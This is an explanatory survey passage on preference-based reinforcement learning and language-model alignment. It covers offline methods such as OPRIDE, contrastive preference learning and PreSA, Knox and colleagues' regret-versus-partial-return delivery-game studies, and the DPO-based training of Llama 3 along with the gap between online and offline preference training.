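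These experiments used simulated labels that always marked the segment with the higher true reward as better. With AWR and 10 to 15 comparisons, choosing the comparisons by disagreement took the policy 93.5% of the way from random performance to the true-reward score in a small maze, and 86.4% in the medium one. Choosing them at random gave 78.2% and 71.6%. But random choice did better on a traffic-merging task, and in both mazes when the researchers trained the policy with CQL.

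### Six people in a maze

In a small study, six people each answered 100 randomly chosen comparisons to teach the ball to reach a goal in the medium maze. The researchers pooled the answers and used disagreement to select 15 for training. The resulting policy scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 using the true rewards and about 30 using constant or zero rewards. All six also successfully taught the counterclockwise laps.

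This is good evidence that people's answers can replace the reward in that task. It doesn't support the method of choosing questions, because answers to 15 questions picked at random from the same pool gave 122.5. When the researchers used each person's answers separately, random choice did slightly better, averaging 119.8 against 117.3. Shin and colleagues suggest that a pool of 100 questions is too small for careful selection to help. With simulated labels, the program could search a log of a million steps.

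### Crowdworkers and scripts

*Uni-RLHF* replaced simulated labels with human ones on a much larger scale. About 100 paid crowdworkers, none with experience in robotics or reinforcement learning, compared segments from a wide range of tasks. They saw instructions and five examples that the researchers had labeled and explained. The researchers also mixed in questions with known answers and discarded the work of people who got too many wrong. On a simulated left turn in traffic, the examples and this filter together raised the crowdworkers' agreement with experts to 98%.

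On average, human labels worked about as well as scripted ones. Across nine logs of walking, hopping and running robots, policies trained with implicit Q-learning (IQL), another offline algorithm, averaged 73.3 with crowdworkers' labels, 73.7 with scripted labels and 81.6 with true rewards. On the driving tasks, policies trained on human labels succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for a carefully designed reward that combined eight factors.

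The averages mask large differences between individual results. On one Hopper log, the policy scored 87.1 with a simple reward model and 22.7 with a transformer, although both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers' answers. In the Atari game Breakout, policies scored 33.5 with human labels, 3.0 with scripted labels and 79.9 with true rewards. Each result comes from three training runs. The researchers suspect that scripted labels miss later consequences, because a script adds up the rewards within a segment, while a person can anticipate what will happen next.

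How much of this performance came from the labels? Li and colleagues also used IQL on the HalfCheetah logs, and their scores with true rewards are within two points of those in *Uni-RLHF*. That makes it reasonable to set their results with zeros beside the crowdworkers' results:

| HalfCheetah log | True rewards | Scripted labels | Crowdworkers' labels | Zeros | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
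| Half-trained policy | 48.3 | 47.0 | 43.3 | 39.3 | 42.2 |
| Many stages of training | 44.5 | 43.0 | 38.0 | 36.1 | 35.9 |
| Half-trained and expert | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 67.9 |

On the first two logs, having people label thousands of segments would have improved almost nothing over plain imitation. On the mixed log, the labels clearly helped, because learning a good policy required separating expert running from mediocre running. The half-trained Hopper log looks like the first two. IQL scored 50.8 on it with crowdworkers' labels, and Li and colleagues got 53.1 with every reward set to zero.

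### Ten comparisons

Recent methods try to learn from far fewer labels. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that disagreement between reward models wastes questions on behavior that no good policy would produce. Their method trains a value function for each reward model in an ensemble and asks about the pair of segments that maximizes

| (V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B)) |

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose the first values A at 10 and B at 4, while the second values A at 5 and B at 7. The score is |5 − (−3)| = 8, and a person's answer will favor one model over the other. If the first model's values are simply 5 higher for both segments, the score is zero, because the models agree on how the segments compare.

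The method also guards against errors in the learned reward. Where the value functions differ most, it uses a smaller discount factor, and values of 0.7 to 0.8 work best. At 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for 3% of its size, so a doubtful estimate has less influence on earlier decisions.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE's individual scores on ten Meta-World tasks average about 67, though the reported average is 65.3. OPRL averaged 30.4 with the same number of comparisons, and the strongest rival averaged 57.0. The choice of comparisons mattered most on the peg insertion task, where OPRIDE scored 79.0. Its score fell to 13.8 when comparisons were chosen at random and to 9.7 when they were chosen by disagreement.

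Yang and colleagues ran the wrong-reward test on seven tasks:

| Task | Zeros | Random rewards | Negated rewards | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| Disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |

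Coffee-push and sweep pass the test easily. On push and soccer, at least one meaningless reward did about as well as ten comparisons, so those scores are poor evidence of learning from feedback. Yang and colleagues made their logs harder than those of Li and colleagues by including a much smaller share of data from nearly successful scripts, but this only partly removed the bias.

The older methods can do worse than all-zero rewards when their reward models are trained on a few badly chosen labels. On push, OPRL scored 10.6 after ten comparisons and the strongest rival scored 30.7, while zeros scored 57.5. On sweep, OPRL scored 6.8 and zeros scored 29.0.

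### Learning the surroundings before the task

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reduces the need for labels by doing most of the learning before people give any preferences. Its method first learns from the log to predict which states each action tends to lead to in the long run. It represents each state as a list of numbers, b, and each task as another list, z, typically with a few hundred entries. It also trains a policy that can be given any z as the task to perform.

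People's comparisons then serve mainly to find the right z. If b(A) is the average summary of the states in segment A, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

exp(z · b(A)) / [exp(z · b(A)) + exp(z · b(B))]

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with z · b in place of a separately trained reward model. Fitting a few hundred numbers takes less data than training a network. In a second stage, the method also adjusts the summaries and the policy to suit the task.

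The main experiments did not use D4RL because of the survival instinct. They used logs from curiosity-driven exploration, with 2,000 scripted preference labels per task. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each simulated body. CLARIFY, a 2025 method, uses learned representations of segments to pick informative comparisons.

| Body | OPRL | CLARIFY | Reward-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
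| Cheetah | 276 | 272 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 249 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 603 | 847 |
| Point mass | 338 | 318 | 571 |

For the quadruped, cutting the labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average return by only about 10%. The method also still outperformed the other methods when the script gave the wrong answer 20% of the time.

These benchmarks include a version of the constant-reward test, because the cheetah has to walk forward in one task and backward in another. A policy trained on a constant reward could not do both, but the method scored 920 and 983 on them. The log's coverage still limited the method. The log for the point mass, a small object that has to reach a corner of a square, contained few visits to the bottom right. The method's average return was 6 when that corner was the goal, compared with 927 for the top left.

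The results were closer on three robot-hand and robot-arm tasks with human labels. The method scored 89.0 on one pen-turning log, against 75.1 for the best alternative, but 70.2 on another, where the best alternative scored 76.3. On pressing a button, it succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 70.0% for the best alternative. None of these tasks has an opposite to serve as a control, so it is harder to tell how much of the success came from people's preferences.

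## A delivery game: what people's comparisons measure

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a person's choice between two segments depends on the total reward in each. Most of the reward models described so far rely on this assumption, but people may judge a segment by something else, such as whether its actions were sensible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, used a simple delivery game to test this assumption.

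### The game and its players

A van moves around a 10 × 10 grid, one square at a time. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock costs another $1, and a coin gives $1 back. The game ends when the van reaches the destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which loses $50. The researchers designed the game so that bad driving would be easy to spot but the best route hard to work out.

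The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The players learned the rules on practice maps and were told that the aim was to make as much money as possible. Each then saw 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also dropped 58 people who did poorly on a quiz about the rules and 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

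The researchers could calculate how good each segment really was because they had set the rewards and taught them to the players. This is rarely possible with human preferences.

### Partial return and regret

One hypothesis is that people compare the reward collected within each segment, which is called its partial return. The other is that they compare regret, meaning how far each segment falls short of the best possible play from the same starting point. When actions have predictable effects,

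regret = V\*(start) − [rewards in the segment + V\*(end)]

where V\* is the return from a state under the best policy. Perfect play has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it.

Suppose every move earns a reward of −1 and two vans each start six moves from the destination. One van drives two moves toward it, and the other drives two moves away from it.

| Segment | V\*(start) | Partial return | V\*(end) | Regret |
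|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves toward | −6 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| Two moves away | −6 | −2 | −8 | 4 |

The table leaves out the $50 for arriving because it would add the same amount to every V\* here. If people compare partial returns, they should choose each van half the time. If they compare regret, the logistic formula with a gap of 4 predicts they will choose the first van 98% of the time.

The hypotheses can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one segment in which a car speeds toward a brick wall and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher partial return because the car has lost no reward yet, but the second has the lower regret.

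When luck affects the outcome, regret is the sum over the steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), the negative of the optimal advantage. The best available decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. Buying a lottery ticket usually has positive regret, even if the ticket wins.

### Which hypothesis predicted the answers

Knox and colleagues fitted a scale for the rewards under each hypothesis and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out answers. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The loss was 0.62 under partial return and 0.57 under regret.

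Regret therefore predicted the answers better, but neither hypothesis predicted them well. The geometric mean probability of the players' answers was 54% under partial return and 56% under regret. Ties explain some of the poor fit, since a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under either hypothesis. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the hypotheses disagree, so the gap between the hypotheses might be smaller for ordinary pairs.

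A more direct test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, players still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position had improved more. Assuming, as Christiano and colleagues did, that people answer at random a fixed fraction of the time didn't improve the predictions.

The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and calculated the best policy for each one. With about 180 answers or more, the rewards learned under either hypothesis always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, those learned under the regret hypothesis did so more often than those learned under the other.

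Regret also has an advantage that doesn't depend on how people think. On 100 random maps, the team generated artificial answers that fitted each hypothesis exactly, then learned from them under the same hypothesis. With 30 comparisons, the learned policies were nearly optimal on 83 maps under regret and 73 under partial return. With 3,000 comparisons, they were nearly optimal on 96 and 91.

In the human experiment, partial return produced policies that did worse than random driving when it used only the first batch of answers. The researchers then collected a second batch, partly from segments that ended at different times, to improve its results.

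### What equal-length comparisons leave out

Those extra segments matter because comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine the reward's zero point. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move doesn't change any of the predicted preferences.

The best policy may nevertheless change completely. In this example, ordinary moves cost 1 and the final move into the destination earns 50:

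| Behavior | Original return | Return after adding 2 per move |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive in 4 moves | 47 | 55 |
| Arrive in 10 moves | 41 | 61 |
| Drive for 100 moves without arriving | −100 | 100 |

The two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, but a policy trained on the second would avoid making the delivery. If every episode had the same length, the constant would raise all returns equally and do no harm. Knox and colleagues suggest this is partly why researchers often force simulated tasks to have a fixed length.

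Another remedy is to include segments that end early and fill the remaining steps with zeros. If one van arrives on its first move and another drives for all three, adding 2 per move raises the first total by 2 and the second by 6, so comparing them provides information about the constant.

Regret avoids the problem because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which segments have zero regret. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judged by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments would identify a reward function with the right set of best policies. This is not guaranteed if people judge by partial return.

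It can also fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a safe route earns 0 and a shortcut has equal chances of winning a prize of 11 or losing 10. The shortcut is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize were 9, the shortcut would be worth −0.5 and the safe route would be better. People who compare outcomes without error rank the prize first, the safe route second and the loss last in both cases, so you can't tell from their answers which route to take. People who compare decisions would prefer the shortcut in the first case, however it turned out, and the safe route in the second.

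### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if people judge by regret, an ordinary reward model trained on their answers learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The usual next stage treats this number as a reward and adds it up over time.

The mistake is harmless if the highest learned value in every state is exactly 0. The best possible return from any state is then also 0, so nothing gained later can make up for a bad action. The best policy takes the highest-scoring action in each state, whatever the discount factor. Learning can also be faster, because the learner can tell immediately from each step's score whether the action was right. In simulations, Q-learning needed less practice with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

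But equal-length comparisons don't guarantee a maximum of 0. In a game where every move has a reward of −1, moving toward the destination has an advantage of 0 and moving away has one of −2. Suppose the learned values are both 1.5 too high, at 1.5 and −0.5. Driving one square forward and one square back then gives a total of 1, so a policy that maximizes the total will go back and forth forever. A policy that picks the move with the highest learned value in each state will still make the delivery.

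The opposite error makes a policy end an episode too early. If every loop back to the same state has a negative total, stopping looks better than continuing, even in a task that should continue. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the learned values in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which way did better.

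Subtracting the highest value in each state would remove the error, but it could change the best policy if people actually judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues prefer to add zero-reward steps after an episode ends. In their tests, this brought the highest values closer to 0, but they did not reach it.

The same argument may explain why standard chatbot training optimizes each response for its own score and ignores later turns of the conversation. Ignoring them would be shortsighted if the score were a reward, but if it is an advantage, it already includes the response's later effects.

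### From advantages to action probabilities

If comparisons provide information about advantages, a policy can be trained on them without a reward model or a value function. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) propose this in *Contrastive Preference Learning*.

They start from a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied:

maximize: average sum of γᵗ [r(s, a) − α log π(a|s)]

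The coefficient α sets the value of variety. The solution has the same form as the one for the KL penalty, with Q\* in place of the reward and no reference policy:

π\*(a|s) = exp(Q\*(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

In this version the value of a state, V\*(s), equals α log Z(s). Dividing by Z(s) is therefore the same as subtracting V\*(s) from Q\*(s, a), which leaves the advantage:

π\*(a|s) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α), so A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

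The last step is to put this expression into the regret formula. S(A) is the sum of γᵗ α log π(a|s) over the steps of segment A. These sums replace the total rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss.

Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the policy gives the two actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the rejected segment 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.20 and 0.06, so the predicted preference is 0.20/0.26, or 77%. Training raises this percentage by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the rejected ones.

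This is ordinary supervised learning on logged segments, with no bootstrapping to carry errors backward and no maximum over noisy estimates. The arbitrary constant also disappears, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Direct preference optimization is a special case in which both segments are single actions from the same state and there is a reference policy.

Poor coverage is still a problem. Suppose people compare venting the greenhouse with drawing the curtain, and each wins half the time. A policy that vents half the time and draws the curtain half the time fits these answers perfectly. So does one that vents 10% of the time, draws the curtain 10% of the time and mists the other 80%, although nobody compared misting with either.

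Hejna and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the loss per comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the one that mostly mists. Training now favors policies that give the logged actions a high probability, much as pessimism does. The researchers also first trained the policy to imitate the log.

### Robot manipulation

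They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, including opening a drawer and picking objects out of a bin. The logs came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A script compared segments of 64 steps by their regret, which it estimated using an expert policy. The main baseline was IQL with a reward model trained on the same labels.

With 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 segments, contrastive preference learning had a higher success rate than IQL on five of the six tasks when the input was the objects' positions, and the two methods were about equal when the input was camera images. With a complete ranking of 2,500 segments, contrastive preference learning did better on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. On images, it trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million for IQL.

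PPO, an algorithm often used to train language models, couldn't consistently beat it even with 3.84 million extra steps of live practice. The researchers found PPO very sensitive to the weight of its KL penalty.

The script judged segments by regret, as the method assumes people do, so these results show how well the method works when that assumption is true. The complete rankings are also unrealistic, because ranking 2,500 segments settles about 3.1 million pairs, far more than people could compare one at a time. Each method's score came from its best stretch of training, which someone with only a log could not identify.

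The results with human answers were less consistent. Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 answers on each of four logs of simulated walking and hopping robots:

| Log | IQL, simple reward model | IQL, transformer reward model | Contrastive preference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, half-trained and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, many stages of training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
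| Hopper, many stages of training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Because there were so few answers, the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. The method therefore still depended on a learned model of people's preferences. The researchers suspect that the method did badly on the second log because one person had labeled it by following rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret. Even the high scores are limited evidence that the method learned from people, because meaningless rewards can also produce good policies on some logs of this kind.

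Other direct methods also avoid a separate reward model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) trains a Q-function and calculates the reward it implies. If an action has a Q of 10 and leads to a state worth 9, then with γ = 0.9 its implied reward is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. The method adjusts Q until these implied rewards fit people's preferences. It performed as well as rivals that had two to ten times as many parameters, but the implied reward keeps changing during training, which sometimes makes learning unstable. *Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes each recorded trajectory as a list of numbers and trains a policy to reproduce the trajectory from its list. It then searches for an ideal list that is closer to the preferred trajectories than to the rejected ones, and runs the policy with that list. Its scores on the four human-labeled logs above add up to 382, compared with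 339 for contrastive preference learning, though the two teams ran their tests separately.

### Separating aims from prohibitions

A preference between two segments combines everything the person cares about. If a driver prefers a fast but dangerous turn to a slow one, the answer doesn't show whether the driver accepted the danger or overlooked it. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, from December 2025, therefore uses separate judgments of which segment does the task better and whether each segment is safe.

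Its method, PreSA, uses the contrastive loss for the preferences. For safety, it scores each segment by how much more likely the policy makes its actions than a reference policy does, and compares that score with the average over the log. A high score counts as a prediction that the segment is safe, and a low one as a prediction that it is unsafe. The training problem is

minimize: preference loss
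subject to: average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ

A weight on the safety requirement increases when the policy falls short of δ and decreases when the policy exceeds it. In a task where a simulated drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the safety cost from 2.21 to 0.72 (below 1 counts as safe), while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

With 10,000 scripted comparisons per task, PreSA kept cost below the limit on 14 of 17 representative tasks. A method that first learned separate models of reward and cost kept cost below the limit on four, though it often earned more reward. Policies that imitated only the segments labeled safe exceeded the limit on average in two of the three groups of tasks.

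The researchers also collected human feedback on simulated driving through intersections and U-turns. Evaluators who didn't know which method had produced each drive judged 85% of PreSA's drives safe, compared with 77% for contrastive preference learning trained on a single overall preference. With about 30 drives per task for each method, the gap is roughly five drives in 60, so it could easily be due to chance.

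The requirement applies only to an average, so a policy can meet it and still make some unsafe actions likely. The paper's theoretical guarantee covers new segments from the same source as the log, but a new policy may reach situations that nobody labeled.

### People may follow neither hypothesis

Judging by regret requires people to recognize the best play, which is doubtful in any task they don't know well. Regret also depends on how much they value later rewards, and Knox and colleagues note that people generally don't discount the future at a constant rate. They also expect that training and interface design can push people toward judging either decisions or outcomes. In a follow-up, they suggest encouraging people to judge in whatever way makes their answers most useful.

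Even in the delivery game, a mixture of the two hypotheses fitted the answers better than either one alone. The researchers gave separate weights to the value of the starting position, the reward along the way and the value of the final position. Pure regret would have weights of −1, 1 and 1, and pure partial return would have 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. The players gave the van's final position almost as much weight as pure regret would, but gave its starting position only about half as much.

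Suppose one van starts four moves from the destination, another starts ten moves away, and both drive two moves straight toward it. Both have zero regret and the same partial return, so either hypothesis predicts that people will choose each van equally often. The fitted mixture predicts that they will choose the closer van about 70% of the time. Contrastive preference learning trained on those choices would make the farther van's moves less likely, although they were the best moves available.

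## Llama 3: training a language model directly on stored preference pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the special case of contrastive preference learning mentioned above, learns from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. In 2024 Meta used it to train Llama 3, a family of language models with up to 405 billion parameters. DPO takes much less computation than the standard method because it needs no reward model and the policy generates no new text during training. But researchers have found that policies often learn less from stored answers than from new ones, even when the human judgments are the same.

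### From the best policy back to the reward

With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the best policy under a KL penalty is, as before,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too many to add up. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so β log Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. This works only when both answers respond to the same prompt. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, what remains is

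margin = β log [π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)]

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

Training usually starts from the reference policy, where the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability that the formula currently gives to the wrong choice, which is 50% at the start, 31% at a margin of 0.8 and 69% at a margin of −0.8. The pairs the policy gets wrong therefore have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model's output can degenerate without this weighting.

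The reference policy should ideally be the model that wrote the stored answers. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the original model.

### A lower loss with both answers less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10. The margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. The loss would fall by the same amount if the chosen answer's log-probability rose by 2 and the rejected answer's fell by 6.

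In the first case, the chosen answer is about 7 times less likely than before, and the rejected one about 22,000 times less likely. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, the lost probability has moved to other answers, which nobody judged. The chosen answer's drop is hard to see in any single token (a word or piece of a word). Over an answer of 284 tokens, it lowers each token's probability by only about 0.7% on average.

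*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which the preferred answers in the stored data became less likely in every run, most sharply when the policy trained only on stored pairs. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, saw both the preferred and the rejected answers become less likely when they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters. But when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on different data, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The researchers suspect that the second data set helped because its pairs often matched a strong model's answer against a weaker model's, so the two answers had less in common.

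Lower probabilities for both answers can even be desirable, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data*. Suppose a model gives a short, a medium and a long answer a probability of one third each, and represents the medium one as halfway between the other two. People compare only the short and medium answers, and prefer the medium. Training might then lower the probabilities of the short and medium answers to 1.6% and 11.7%, and raise that of the long answer to 86.7%. The policy has extrapolated correctly if people like the long answer best, but wrongly if they like the medium one best, and the stored pairs don't show which is the case.

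### Six rounds at Meta

Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes six rounds of this training. After each round, Meta deployed several models that differed in their training data and methods. Annotators held conversations with these models and, at each turn, compared answers from two of them. They rated the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta also encouraged them to improve the preferred answer, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change. Some comparisons therefore rank three answers, with the edited one first.

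About 82% of the comparisons covered general English, and the rest covered coding, reasoning, tool use and other languages. Meta trained only on pairs in which one answer was rated "better" or "significantly better" than the other, and discarded pairs with smaller differences. As the models improved, Meta asked annotators for harder prompts in areas where the models were still weak.

Each round had three main stages:

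1. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference pairs it had collected so far.
2. The best recent model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. These answers, along with other examples, served as material for imitation.
3. The model that came out of the imitation stage trained with DPO, mainly on the newest preference pairs.

Meta used a reward model to choose examples for Llama 3 to imitate, but the DPO loss did not use it. Meta favored the newest preference pairs for DPO because they came from the best models of earlier rounds, so their answers were closer to what the policy would write.

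Meta set β to 0.1 and made two changes to the loss. The first excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends an answer. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so a loss that includes them pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected this conflict was the cause.

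The second change added 0.2 times the negative log-probability of the chosen answer to the loss, partly to stop chosen answers from becoming less likely. The strength of this effect depends on whether the term is summed or averaged over the answer's tokens. If it is summed, the drop of 2 in the earlier example adds 0.4 to the loss, more than the 0.32 by which the DPO loss fell. If it is averaged over 284 tokens, the drop adds only about 0.001.

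Meta also tried methods that learn from newly written answers, including PPO. It chose DPO because DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests.

Both the answers and the judgments were fixed during each DPO stage, but after each round annotators judged answers from newer models. If DPO had raised the probability of bad text that nobody had judged, that text could appear among the next round's rejected answers. DeepMind's robot team corrected its reward model in much the same way. Llama 3's success is therefore good evidence for repeated rounds of stored pairs, but it doesn't show how well a single fixed set would have worked.

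### Stored answers against new ones

Tang and colleagues directly tested a single frozen set of preference pairs. They used four public collections, covering summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers and general chat. They relabeled all the pairs with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters.

The offline policy trained on these pairs directly. For the online policy, a smaller preference model was first trained on the same pairs and then judged new answers as the policy generated them. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the same loss, a relative of DPO called IPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. The large preference model then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

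Both kinds of policy improved at first, then got worse as they moved further from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful answers. If anything, the comparison favored the offline policies, because the researchers tried many training settings for them and only one for the online policies.

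The advantage is puzzling because the online policies had no additional human judgments. Their preference model was trained only on the same stored pairs.

One possible reason is that new text covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order repeats the online run. In random order, the offline policy did little better than before, except on general chat, where it came close to the online policy. Slight shuffling did no harm. A policy seems to benefit from training on answers similar to those it would currently write, which a thoroughly shuffled log rarely provides at the right time.

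Better answers in the logged data didn't close the gap between offline and online policies either. The researchers trained offline policies on answers from the finished online policies, which had very high win rates. The new policies were only slightly better than the starting model and far worse than the online policies.

The most useful change was to have the starting model write at least one answer in each pair. Pairs from the starting model and an online policy at step 800 worked better than pairs from online policies at steps 800 and 4,000. This supports Meta's decision to rely on the newest pairs.

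The preference models were also better than the policies at identifying the preferred answer in a pair. They were right on about 70% to 90% of the training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. But offline policies that classified pairs more accurately did not write better answers. The online policies wrote the best answers, yet ranked the stored pairs correctly less than half the time.

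The researchers also tried replacing the loss with plain imitation of the winning answer. A gap remained on most tasks, but shuffled online data now worked about as well as live training, so coverage may explain much of the difference for that simpler loss. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The largest Llama 3 model is about 37 times the size of the largest policy in this study, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would remain at that scale.

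### Where the KL penalty applies

Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how each method applies the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning calculates the penalty on answers that the new policy writes, so the penalty rises when the policy starts to produce unusual text. DPO applies the penalty only through the probabilities of stored answers.

DPO therefore provably needs the stored data to cover every answer that any candidate policy might give. Online reinforcement learning needs the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, provided the reward model's scores are bounded.

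Their proof uses three possible answers, of which the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO learns rewards for those two that are each 0.01 too low. At β = 0.1, each answer then has exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have, and the remaining 10% goes to the third answer. Since the reference policy never gives that answer, the KL divergence is infinite, even though the fit to the data is nearly perfect. Real language models give every text some probability, so their divergence would be large rather than infinite.

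The remedy they propose, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs. The policy also writes some new answers during training, and a separate KL penalty applies to those. Nobody has to judge the new answers, and there is still no reward model. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Policy size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
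|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These are averages of three runs. The larger policy's improvement is well outside the variation between runs, but the smaller policy's is less certain. HyPO still won less often than PPO.

The researchers also used DPO and HyPO to further train Meta's finished 8-billion-parameter chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat, its win rate (adjusted for answer length) rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, another chat test, its score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but was almost unchanged with HyPO, at 8.09.

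### χPO: a penalty that grows faster

HyPO applies the KL penalty in more places. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the penalty itself is too weak. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Let z be the probability of an answer under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses β log z for each answer, and χPO uses

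β (z + log z)

The extra z is equivalent to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. It hardly changes the loss when z is below 1, so the loss would still be 0.37 in the earlier example, where both answers became less likely. The extra z has a large effect when z is above 1. Suppose the rejected answer keeps its original probability and the loss falls to 0.37 only because the chosen answer becomes more likely. The chosen answer then has to become about 3,000 times as likely with DPO, but only about 7 times as likely with χPO.

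This limits the damage from a wrong guess about an answer that nobody judged. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers. In the version below, there are ten stored pairs, and neither of the two rare answers appears in them, which happens about 12% of the time. The data therefore can't show which of the two is good, and the fit happens to favor the wrong one. The last three columns show how often each policy gives each answer, with β = 0.1.

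| Answer | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | under 0.1% | 1.6% |

The average true reward is 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. DPO made both judged answers less likely, including the decent one, and moved nearly all the probability to an answer that nobody saw. A larger β would reduce this error, but no value of β raises DPO's average above 0.34.

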